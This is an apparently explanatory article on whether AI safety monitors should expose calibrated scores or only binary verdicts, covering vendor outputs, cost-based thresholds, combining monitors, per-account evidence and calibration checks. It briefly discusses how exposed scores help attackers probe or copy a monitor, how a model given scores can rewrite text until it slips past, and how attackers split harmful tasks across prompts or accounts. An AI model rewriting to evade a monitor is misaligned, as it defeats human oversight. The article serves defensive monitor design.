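# Should AI Safety Monitors Return Calibrated Scores or Only Binary Verdicts?

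## What a safety monitor returns and who reads it

A safety monitor is a classifier or language model that judges whether an AI system's input, output or action is unsafe. Companies that offer chatbots and AI agents run monitors alongside their main models. Separate monitors may check a user's message before it reaches the model, the model's answer before it reaches the user, and a command before an agent executes it. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI also offer monitors that outside developers use to check text and images in their own products.

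Most monitors compute a score before reaching a verdict. Some services return that score, some return a coarse grade, and some return only a binary verdict. A score lets downstream people and software set their own threshold, combine the monitor's evidence with other evidence, and pick out uncertain cases for review. It also helps anyone trying to find an input that passes, or to copy the monitor by sending it many queries. A binary verdict gives less information to these people and to legitimate users.

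### One request, from input to action

Suppose a customer types a message to a shop's AI assistant. The shop's software sends the text to a monitor, which computes a *score* of 0.3, a graded number that doesn't yet involve a decision. The shop has set a *threshold* of 0.2, and any case that scores above it counts as flagged. The message is therefore flagged, and this yes-or-no result is the *verdict*. The software then takes an action, which could be to refuse the message, log it and carry on, or hold it for an employee to review. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, suggests blocking, letting through, retrying and human review as responses that a developer can attach to a score.

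A single request may go through this chain many times. AWS offers checks before a prompt goes to the model, after the model responds, before a software tool runs and after the tool returns a result. An AI agent, which repeatedly plans, calls tools and reads the results, often takes dozens of steps for one request, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026).

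Providers differ in which steps they leave to the developer. The response format in AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* includes scores but has no field for a verdict, so the developer sets the threshold and chooses the action. OpenAI's moderation service returns both scores and a verdict. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, handles every step itself, from score to action, and reports the outcome.

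### A small example with numbers

Imagine 10,000 messages, 200 of them unsafe, and a monitor that only ever gives three different scores.

| Score | Messages | Unsafe | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| 0.002 | 9,600 | 20 | 9,580 |

The *base rate*, the share of all cases that are unsafe, is 200 in 10,000, or 2 per cent. The monitor is *calibrated*, meaning its scores match how often the messages are unsafe. 90 per cent of the messages scored 0.9 are unsafe, as are 30 per cent of those scored 0.3 and about 0.2 per cent of those scored 0.002.

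At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags 100 messages. Its *recall*, the share of unsafe messages that it flags, is 90 out of 200, or 45 per cent. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless messages that it flags, is 10 out of 9,800, or about 0.1 per cent. At a threshold of 0.2, the monitor flags 400 messages, recall doubles to 90 per cent, and the false positive rate rises to 2.2 per cent. Despite this low rate, 220 of the 400 flagged messages are harmless, because harmless messages outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1.

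At the lower threshold, the 100 messages scored 0.9 and the 300 scored 0.3 get the same verdict, although nine in ten of the first group are unsafe and only three in ten of the second. A reader who receives scores can refuse the first group and send the second to a person, but a reader who receives only verdicts cannot tell the groups apart.

However, the scores are calibrated only for traffic like this. Suppose the shop moves the monitor to a product where the base rate is a tenth as high, and the monitor separates unsafe messages from harmless ones as well as before. Of 10,000 messages, 20 are now unsafe, and a threshold of 0.2 flags 18 of them along with about 224 harmless ones. Only about 4 per cent of the messages scored 0.3 are unsafe. An operator therefore has to measure calibration on its own traffic before it can treat a score as a probability.

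### Three kinds of number that go by the name of score

The example treated 0.3 as a probability. In commercial products, such a score may be a probability, a severity rating, or a value that only ranks cases, and the field's label does not reliably show which.

A *probability* score estimates how likely it is that the content is unsafe, while a *severity* score grades how bad the content is. Google's *Safety and content filters* says that each harm category gets both scores, and either can be high while the other is low. *Safety settings*, Google's guide for Gemini developers, illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, but a reader might think the second is more severe. The Gemini service blocks on probability alone, so its filter is less useful than the settings might suggest to developers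 most worried about rare but severe content. Weighing expected harm requires both scores, because a 5 per cent chance of working weapon instructions may deserve more attention than a near-certain mild insult.

Severity scores are the easiest to misread as probabilities, because they often use a scale from 0 to 1. Amazon's run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. AWS's *Score definitions* says they measure how strongly the content matches the category's definition, which is separate from the model's confidence. Microsoft's guide to harm categories for Azure AI Content Safety ties severity to the consequences of showing the content, on a scale from 0 to 7. It rates "Some people just need to be slapped" at level 3 for violence and a plan to threaten a hospital with explosives at level 7. A monitor could assign both ratings with high confidence. To convert severity levels into probabilities, an operator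 would have to collect cases at each level and count how many its own reviewers judge unsafe.

Confidence and severity are easy to confuse because Amazon's products use both. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes the older content filters, which sort text into four grades of *confidence*, where high confidence of hate means that the text is likely to be hateful. The newer checks return *severity* for hate, violence, insults, sexual content and misconduct, and confidence for personal data such as e-mail addresses. If a developer reuses a threshold from the older filters for one of those five categories, it applies to a different scale and selects text by how severe it is instead of how likely it is to be harmful.

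A *ranking* score only orders cases by risk, with riskier cases scoring higher. Squaring every score would keep the same order, so it would lose no information. A developer can still choose a threshold by testing several on labeled examples, but a score of 0.3 means nothing by itself.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's moderation scores are calibrated probabilities. An earlier version of the documentation, which a user quotes in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's current guide drops the warning and describes each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category. Mozilla.ai, whose software wraps several companies' monitors in a common interface, describes the scores as calibrated probabilities in *OpenAI Moderation*. OpenAI's published performance figures neither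 support nor refute that description. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are unsafe, and the curve plots it against recall as the threshold moves. The area depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly calibrated monitor can still do well on it. The document has no calibration figures. It is safest for developers to treat the scores as a ranking until they have checked them on their own cases.

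Misreading a score can affect which content a developer allows. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports that the service flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35, and asks whether to let flagged images through whenever the score is under 50 per cent. Someone points out in reply that OpenAI does not publish the thresholds behind its flags and that they are not 0.5. The replier is only guessing about how OpenAI sets them, but the flag does rule out a threshold of 0.5 for that image, since none of the thirteen posted scores is near 0.5. The developer's rule might still work for someone who wants to allow toy weapons and skulls, but it would need testing on such images because 0.5 is not a natural dividing line.

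### Four readers

Who sees the output matters as much as what kind of number it is.

The monitor's result goes first to the enforcement system of the operator, the company that runs the monitor. This system can use the full score without anyone outside the company seeing it, and it can do more than block requests. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how a developer can have a declined request passed automatically to another Claude model, with routing that depends on the policy category the monitor named. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation that allow a fallback can go straight to the substitute model. None of this requires publishing the score, so the case for releasing scores has to rest on their value to someone other than the operator.

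A monitor's scores are usually meant for the developer who builds a product on it. A crime fiction site and a children's homework helper need different thresholds for violence, so a provider's single verdict will suit at most one of them. OpenAI advises developers to treat its scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block, and suggests using them for logging, routing, audit trails and human review queues.

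The user whose content the monitor judges also has an interest in its output. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* acknowledges that filters aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons occasionally block legitimate requests. A biologist whose request is wrongly blocked wants to know what happened and what to change, but an attacker whose request is blocked wants the same information.

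The monitored model can also read the monitor's output, though by default it may receive nothing. When one of Google's filters blocks a response, it clears the content and, according to Google, gives the model no feedback. A developer can accidentally expose the score by writing software that responds to a flag by asking the model to try again and includes the score in the new prompt. The model can then keep rewriting until the score drops. The final text may be safer, or it may only be phrased in a way that the monitor misses. Training a model on the monitor's scores carries the same risk on a larger scale.

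These readers have different interests. The operator wants to stop misuse without revealing where the boundary is, the developer wants control over the errors in its own product, and the user wants an answer or at least a reason. A model that receives the monitor's output as feedback will drift towards whatever the monitor passes. The roles also overlap, because an attacker can open a developer account and a developer can show users anything the service returns.

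### What four current services return

The table sets out what a developer receives from each service.

| Service | What comes back | What the number means | Who sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moderation endpoint | An overall flag, plus a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories | The model's confidence that the category applies | OpenAI for the flags, the developer for any rule built on the scores |
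| Microsoft, Azure AI Content Safety | A severity for each harm category: 0, 2, 4 or 6, or any level from 0 to 7 for text on request | How serious the consequences of showing the content are | The developer |
| AWS, Bedrock guardrail checks | A severity in six steps from 0 to 1 for each category of harm or attack, and a confidence score for personal data | How closely the content matches the category, or how sure the model is that personal data is present | The developer |
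| Anthropic, Claude API | A refusal, usually with a policy category and a short explanation | No number | Anthropic |

These products do different jobs, which explains much of the last column. OpenAI's endpoint, Azure AI Content Safety and Bedrock's checks help developers enforce their own rules. Anthropic's monitor enforces Anthropic's rules on everyone who uses its models, including developers, so the person who would receive a score might be the one the monitor is meant to stop.

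Microsoft returns graded scores for some checks and a binary verdict for another. According to its *Text Operations*, text is graded on four levels by default, each of which merges two adjacent levels of a longer scale, so 2 and 3 are both returned as 2. Images can be graded only on the four levels. Prompt Shields, Microsoft's tool for detecting attempts to subvert a model's instructions, returns only true or false, according to its quickstart. Amazon grades the same kind of attack in six steps. Two of the largest vendors have therefore made opposite choices for the category of input whose sender is most likely to be an adversary. Neither explains its choice in its documentation, and the difference may be a matter of product design rather than a security judgement.

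OpenAI now lets developers request moderation scores along with a generated answer, but the model generates the answer regardless. If the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after it is complete, so a developer who wants to stop harmful text before a user reads it has to hold the answer back until then. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model that produces the scores, and warns that policies relying on them may need recalibration.

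Anthropic's monitor can stop a response before the model writes anything or partway through. The refusal comes back as a successful response, so software that checks only for errors will miss it. It sometimes includes one of five categories: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and a general category for everything else. In three of the five, Anthropic charges for requests refused before any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Developers who count refusals should count the monitor's separately from the model's own. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the model's own refusals are ordinary text without the refusal marker.

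### From full score to silence

The most detailed output a safety monitor can return is a score at full precision. The violence score in the forum thread had sixteen decimal places, enough for a slight change to the input to show up in the number. A monitor can also round the score to eight, six or four levels. A verdict with a category, such as Anthropic's refusals, gives less detail, and a bare verdict, such as the true or false from Prompt Shields, gives less still. In the most restrictive option, the operator acts on the verdict and tells the user nothing.

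Anthropic tried that last option in June 2026, when it released its model Fable 5. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users…* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the model silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable one. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document, but users could not tell whether it had applied to a particular request. A silent downgrade keeps an attacker from learning that a monitor has flagged the request, unless the drop in quality reveals it. It also leaves honest researchers with worse answers and no reason to suspect a downgrade. A day after the release, following criticism from AI researchers, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the downgrade visible and have its API return a reason. The safeguard would then return a verdict with a category, while the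 score stayed inside the company.

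## Finding the decisions that a score would improve

A score is more useful than a verdict only when it changes what the software or staff acting on the monitor's output do. An operator that refuses every flagged message would refuse the same messages whether the monitor returned 0.3 or 0.9. To find out whether a score would help, an operator can replay past cases whose true labels it knows, once with verdicts and once with scores, and compare how much harm the mistakes cause. Scores are most likely to make a difference where the software or staff set their own threshold, combine several monitors, or add up evidence over many requests from one account.

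### Setting a threshold from the cost of mistakes

Suppose a calibrated monitor gives a message a probability p of being unsafe. Let C_FP be the cost of blocking a harmless message and C_FN the cost of passing an unsafe one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

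p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. Only the ratio of the two error costs matters here, so an operator doesn't have to put a number on the cost of a wrong block, as long as it can say how many wrong blocks it would accept to avoid one wrong pass.

Suppose a wrong pass is 9 times as bad as a wrong block for the crime fiction site, and 99 times as bad for the children's homework helper. The site's threshold is then 1/10, or 0.1, and the helper's is 1/100, or 0.01. Suppose also that each receives 1,000 messages with a score of 0.05, of which 50 are unsafe and 950 are harmless. The harm totals below count each wrong block as 1.

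| Product | Cost of blocking all 1,000 | Cost of passing all 1,000 | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime fiction site | 950 | 450 | Pass |
| Homework helper | 950 | 4,950 | Block |

A provider that returns one fixed verdict must either flag or pass these messages. Flagging them adds 500 units of avoidable loss for the fiction site, and passing them adds 4,000 for the homework helper.

The consequences of a decision can also vary from case to case within one product. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one loses it $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of the amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15 per cent, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4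 per cent. Likewise, an AI agent's command to delete a temporary file should have a different threshold from its command to transfer money. The software that runs the agent can identify the pending command, but it can only apply the right threshold if it has the score.

The formula is only as accurate as the probabilities put into it. In *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, Sheng and Ling (2006) compared it with the simpler method of trying every threshold on labeled data and keeping the one with the lowest misclassification cost. The search gave lower costs on 9 of 12 datasets, and it works even with scores that only rank cases. The search doesn't work for the bank, which needs a different threshold for every payment and can't search for each one separately.

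Calibrated probabilities also let one set of scores serve readers who weigh errors differently. According to *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026), Foster and Vohra showed that adjusting a perfectly calibrated predictor's scores cannot improve the result under any "proper" loss, meaning any scoring rule under which the true probability is the best report. Readers can therefore take the score at face value and apply their own weighting of errors. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) adds that when prediction is separate from decision, the predictor remains usable if that weighting changes. Calibration does not guarantee that the scores are informative, however. In the shop example, where 2 per cent of messages were unsafe, a monitor that gave every message a score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but useless.

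### What happens when the rules get stricter or looser

The homework helper and the fiction site may disagree about which content is unsafe, as well as about how bad each kind of error is. A probability of "unsafe" under someone else's definition doesn't resolve the disagreement over definitions. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing monitors perform when the definition changes.

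They built a benchmark of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 prompt-response pairs. A language model proposed severity labels, which human annotators checked and corrected. The five labels are benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict regime counts only benign content as safe, the moderate regime adds low-severity content, and the loose regime also adds moderate-severity content.

Ding and colleagues' own monitor, FlexGuard, returns a harm category and a severity score from 0 to 100. To train it, they had a language model grade existing safety data against a written rubric, then adjusted the grades to fit the data's original safe or unsafe labels. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the results, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct categories and for scores close to the adjusted grades. A developer can use the rubric's thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three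 regimes, or tune a threshold on a small labeled sample. Ding and colleagues use "calibrated" to mean that the score matches severity, so the cost formula doesn't apply to it.

The table gives the F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in per cent) on prompts for FlexGuard and for Qwen3Guard, an open monitor with a strict and a loose setting. The last row gives the calculated F1 of a monitor that flags every prompt.

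| Monitor | Strict regime | Moderate regime | Loose regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard verdicts, strict setting | 82.55 | 71.36 | 54.75 |
| Qwen3Guard verdicts, loose setting | 58.02 | 64.65 | 66.74 |
| Qwen3Guard score, tuned thresholds | 83.01 | 75.23 | 67.06 |
| FlexGuard score, tuned thresholds | 83.99 | 83.08 | 78.26 |
| Flagging every prompt | 66.67 | 54.55 | 40.00 |

A developer who can use only Qwen3Guard's strict verdicts loses almost 28 points when the developer's policy becomes loose. Tuning a threshold on the score recovers about 12 of those points, but switching to the loose setting recovers nearly as many. The score has a clear advantage only in the moderate regime, where it beats the better of the two settings by about 4 points. For this monitor, most of the benefit comes from having a choice of thresholds, which a provider could offer while still returning only verdicts.

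Part of the drop occurs because F1 falls when unsafe cases become rarer, and half the prompts are unsafe under the strict regime but only a quarter under the loose one. A monitor that flagged 90 per cent of unsafe prompts and 10 per cent of harmless ones in both regimes would see its F1 fall from 90 to about 82. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 for this reason and reports recall at a fixed limit on false positives. Comparing rows within the same column is safer, and in the loose regime FlexGuard leads Qwen3Guard's tuned score by 11 points.

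That lead probably reflects what each score measures. Qwen3Guard's score is the model's probability of answering "unsafe", so raising the threshold means that doubtful cases are no longer flagged, and those aren't necessarily the mild ones. When Ding and colleagues trained FlexGuard's base model only on safe and unsafe labels and tuned thresholds on its probabilities, its average F1 across the regimes was 64.31, against 81.78 for FlexGuard. FlexGuard had an advantage, because the same kind of rubric shaped both its training grades and the benchmark's labels. Even so, a developer should ask for a severity score to change how strict a product is, and for a probability to weigh the harm of false alarms against the harm of missed unsafe content.

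### Combining two monitors

Two monitors' results can each make a case only slightly suspicious even when the combined evidence is strong. The odds that a case is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is harmless. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999. If one monitor's result is 20 times as likely for an unsafe case as for a harmless one, it multiplies the odds by 20. They become 20 to 999, a probability of about 2 per cent. If a second, independent monitor also multiplies the odds by 20, they become 400 to 999, a probability of about 29 per cent.

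Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent, which is appropriate if a wrong pass is 9 times as bad as a wrong block. Each monitor's score is far below that, so both verdicts are "safe". A developer who receives only the verdicts will pass the request, whether the rule is to block when either monitor flags or only when both do, while a developer who receives both scores can block it. An operator that controls both monitors could also lower each threshold to 1 per cent and require two flags, but this would treat a score of 1.5 per cent the same as one of 9 per cent.

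Averaging the two scores gives 2 per cent, which is wrong. The correct method for calibrated scores is to convert each to odds, multiply them, and divide once by the base-rate odds, because both scores already include the base rate. Odds also make it easy to adjust a score for a product with a different base rate. Elkan's formula for this amounts to multiplying the score's odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones, and it gives the fall from 30 to about 4 per cent in the shop example. The formula assumes that unsafe messages in the new product resemble those in the old one, and that harmless messages do too.

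The 29 per cent figure assumes that one monitor's score doesn't help to predict the other's among unsafe cases, or among harmless ones. If the second monitor is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 2 per cent. If the scores are partly dependent, the second monitor has to multiply the odds by at least 5.55 to reach the 10 per cent threshold. If it multiplies them by only 3, the probability is 5.7 per cent and the request should pass.

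Language models' errors are often far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The figure may not carry over from forecasting to safety monitoring, but buying monitors from two vendors doesn't guarantee independence.

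*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats each model's tendency to err on a case as a mix of a factor that all the models share and a factor of its own, with a correlation ρ between any two models. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of unsafe cases and ρ is 0, 1 per cent of unsafe cases get past both. If ρ is 0.5, about 3.2 per cent do, so a developer who assumed independence would underestimate the joint failures by a factor of about three.

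In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined monitors by averaging their logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so averaging two logits ranks cases in the same order as multiplying their odds. They tested pairs of monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons-related information out of a model. The best pair combined a separate classifier with a probe, a small monitor that reads the main model's internal activations. Combining two separate classifiers helped only modestly, and their scores were more closely correlated than those of the classifier and the probe. They chose the weights on the same data they used for testing, which inflates every pair's results, but equal weights did almost as well for the best pair.

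The production version gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. An operator can combine monitor scores internally, so it has reason to release them for this purpose only if someone outside has other evidence to add, such as a bank that uses a provider's monitor alongside its own fraud model.

### Adding up weak evidence across an account

The same arithmetic applies to a series of requests. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts is trying to misuse a model, and one account sends five requests, each three times as likely to come from a misuser as from an honest customer. The probability of misuse is 0.3 per cent after one request and about 20 per cent after five, provided the requests are independent evidence and not five versions of one question. Ordinary requests have to lower the probability, or the monitor will eventually flag every heavy user.

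In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested a practical version of this against attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Their defense scores every prompt and collects each user's highest-scoring ones, up to 30. A language model then reads the collection and decides whether the user is harmful. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. Using the collection raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a version of Llama Guard that they had trained on similar attacks. Llama-3-70B, the stronger model, seems to have been better at connecting the prompts.

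This defense needs scores because it has to rank prompts that would all pass individually. If it kept only flagged prompts, it would keep nothing from an attacker who never triggered a flag. Keeping the most suspicious prompts also works better than keeping the most recent ones, which an attacker can push out with harmless requests. But enough harmless requests still raised the false positive rate considerably for every detector in the test, and the method relies on the attacker staying with one account.

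*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for catching attackers who use many accounts. The system groups similar requests from different users and adds up the highest scores in each group. If the total is high enough, a language model reviews the group. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8 per cent of attacks while refusing 1.47 per cent of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor with the same false positive rate caught 55 per cent. The advantage was larger when harmful traffic was more common. However, a determined attacker could still disguise the pieces of an attack well enough that the system would not group them.

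A developer can add up scores for its own customers, but only the provider can compare accounts across developers, so for attacks spread over several products, the score is again most useful inside the provider.

### The case for a verdict

Scores leave the developer to decide when to block, and the developer may do this badly or not at all. If a developer using a service like AWS's, which returns no verdict, forgets to write a blocking rule, the monitor won't block anything. A verdict works as soon as the developer connects it to an action. Verdicts are also easier to maintain, because when a provider upgrades its model, it can reset the threshold for everyone, while a developer using scores has to notice the change and test again.

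Facial recognition offers a well-known example of a badly set threshold. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photos of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. Suppe (2018), in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*, reports that the group kept the software's default "confidence threshold" of 80 per cent. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of colour. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018), Amazon replied that 80 per cent suited many general uses but not public safety, for which it recommended 99 per cent.

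Police didn't necessarily follow the recommendation. *About Face*, by the US government watchdog group POGO, cites a Gizmodo report that one police client used the software below 99 per cent and that Amazon had worked with that client. Scores create an accountability problem because the provider supplies the score and the customer chooses the threshold, so each can blame the other for a wrong match. In GCN's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018), Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the threshold as a trade-off and puts responsibility on the end user. With a verdict, the provider chooses the threshold and can publish the error rates at that threshold.

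But a verdict alone wouldn't have solved the problem. If Amazon had fixed the threshold at 80 per cent, the software would have made the same 28 errors, and careful users couldn't have raised the threshold. The case does support a conservative default, with documentation of the uses it suits.

Even people with labeled data can choose a bad threshold. In Ding and colleagues' results for responses under the moderate regime, the monitor WildGuard had an F1 of 77.54 with its own verdicts and 54.55 after they tuned its threshold. Flagging every response would also give 54.55, so the tuned threshold was probably low enough to do that. Before using a tuned threshold, a developer should compare its results with the provider's verdicts on cases not used for tuning.

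### When a verdict loses nothing

A verdict is as good as a score when the reader has only two actions to choose from, would set the same threshold as the provider for every case, and has no other evidence to combine with the result. The score would then lead to the same action in every case. A score can improve decisions if the reader wants to send uncertain cases to a person, if errors do more harm in some cases than in others, or if the reader keeps a running total for each account.

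Different thresholds can also lead to the same decisions. The example monitor in the previous section gave only the scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.002, so the fiction site's threshold of 0.1 and the homework helper's of 0.01 would flag the same messages. Before releasing scores to serve readers who weigh errors differently, an operator should count how many real cases fall between the thresholds those readers would choose, and multiply by the harm the wrong action would do in each. A binary verdict is enough if the total is small.

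## Checking that the score means what it says

The cost formula treats a score of 0.05 as a 5 per cent chance that a message is unsafe. If 20 per cent of messages with that score are unsafe, a developer who relies on the formula will let through many that should be blocked. An operator can check for this before releasing scores by having reviewers label a sample of its own traffic.

### Measuring the gap

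The operator samples messages the monitor was not trained on, and reviewers label each one unsafe or harmless. The operator then sorts the messages into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with the share of its messages that are unsafe. A *reliability diagram* plots that share against the average score. If the monitor is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If its scores are too high, the points lie below it.

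*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of messages in each bin. Adapted to a monitor's score, the formula in Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, is:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |u_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of messages in bin b, N is the total number of messages, u_b is the share of messages in the bin that are unsafe, and s_b is their average score. The table shows the calculation for an invented sample of 1,000 messages.

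| Score range | Messages | Average score | Share unsafe | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 800 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.012 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.055, or 5.5 per cent. The 800 easy messages keep this figure low, even though only 65 per cent of the messages in the top bin are unsafe, against an average score of 0.95. Adding another 9,000 easy messages would reduce ECE to about 1.5 per cent without any change to the monitor, while ECE for the 200 messages above 0.25 is 23.5 per cent. An operator should therefore calculate ECE separately for the range of scores in which its readers make decisions. Guo and colleagues also describe *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, which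 is 0.30 here.

The top bin has only 40 messages, so its true unsafe share could plausibly be from 50 to 80 per cent. Labeling more high-scoring messages narrows that range much faster than enlarging the whole sample, as long as the operator still weights each bin by its share of real traffic.

Many published calibration figures measure the monitor's confidence in whichever label it chose, so a score of 0.1 counts as 90 per cent confidence in "safe". Errors can then cancel out. Suppose 100 messages score 0.9 and all are unsafe, while another 100 score 0.1 and 20 are unsafe. The monitor labels 180 of the 200 correctly, which matches its 90 per cent confidence, but both scores are 10 percentage points too low. To use the score in the cost formula, a developer needs a calibration figure based on the probability of "unsafe".

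ECE also can't detect the flaw in the previous section's monitor that gave every message a score of 0.02, because that monitor's ECE is zero. The *Brier score* can. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for unsafe, 0 for harmless), so lower is better. That monitor's Brier score is 0.0196, and the shop's monitor's is 0.0092.

All these measures depend on which labels count as correct. Reviewers who apply a stricter policy will find the same scores too low. *ProbGuard* (2026) avoids a single fixed label by estimating the risk that a partly written answer will turn out unsafe. It takes its target from 16 sampled continuations, so its score describes what a particular model is likely to write next.

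### Repairing the scores

An operator can often repair calibration without retraining the monitor, by fitting a formula that converts its scores into better calibrated ones. The operator needs one set of labeled cases to fit the formula and another to test it.

*Temperature scaling* divides the score's logit, the logarithm of its odds, by a constant T. When T is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5, which suits a monitor that is too confident in both directions. *Platt scaling* multiplies the logit by one constant, a, and adds another, b. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b set to 0. *Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. It can correct errors of almost any shape, but it needs more data and may give the same new score to messages that had different scores before.

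The shift is essential for the monitor in the table because its scores are too high throughout. A temperature of 2 would help by lowering 0.95 to 0.81, but it would also raise 0.40 to 0.45 and 0.03 to 0.15, moving both further from the observed shares. Platt scaling with a = 0.7 and b = −1.1 turns the four average scores into about 0.03, 0.20, 0.34 and 0.72, much closer to the observed shares of 0.02, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.65.

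None of these repairs makes the monitor better at telling unsafe messages from harmless ones. Temperature and Platt scaling keep messages in the same order (provided a is positive) and can't separate tied scores, so the recall available at any given false positive rate stays the same.

General-purpose language models used as monitors often give many inputs the same score. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing. Across almost 40,000 emails, Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. With Claude's raw scores, a threshold meant to flag 1 per cent of legitimate emails flagged 4 per cent. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed the 11 values, but the threshold still fell between the same two, so every decision stayed the same.

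### How well calibrated existing monitors are

Open monitors tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on 12 public datasets, taking each monitor's confidence from the probabilities of its possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe". WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error on prompts, at 14.4 per cent, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4 per cent. Several monitors made most of their predictions with over 90 per cent confidence.

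Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the text. On responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safety training, Llama Guard 2 had an ECE of 5.8 per cent when the responses came from Qwen and 39.4 per cent when they came from Zephyr. An operator that replaces its main model should therefore test the monitor's calibration again, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

Temperature scaling can work very well on data similar to the data it was fitted on. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as monitors on seven benchmarks, using about 200 items from each, with roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. All six models were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the items reduced ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

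Liu and colleagues had much less success when they fitted the temperature on one dataset, XSTest, and applied it to the others. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5 to 9.4 per cent on XSTest, but its average over all seven prompt datasets fell only from 28.5 to 26.3 per cent. MD-Judge's average ECE on responses rose from 11.4 to 14.5 per cent. A temperature fitted by a vendor may therefore do little to improve calibration for a customer whose traffic differs from the vendor's test data.

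A better-calibrated model can be worse at detecting harm. Among the five models that Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7 per cent, but missed 54 per cent of harmful items, while Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 16.8 per cent and missed 7.5 per cent. Gemma's confidence was also much better at separating its correct decisions from its mistakes, which is what matters when an operator sends doubtful cases to a person.

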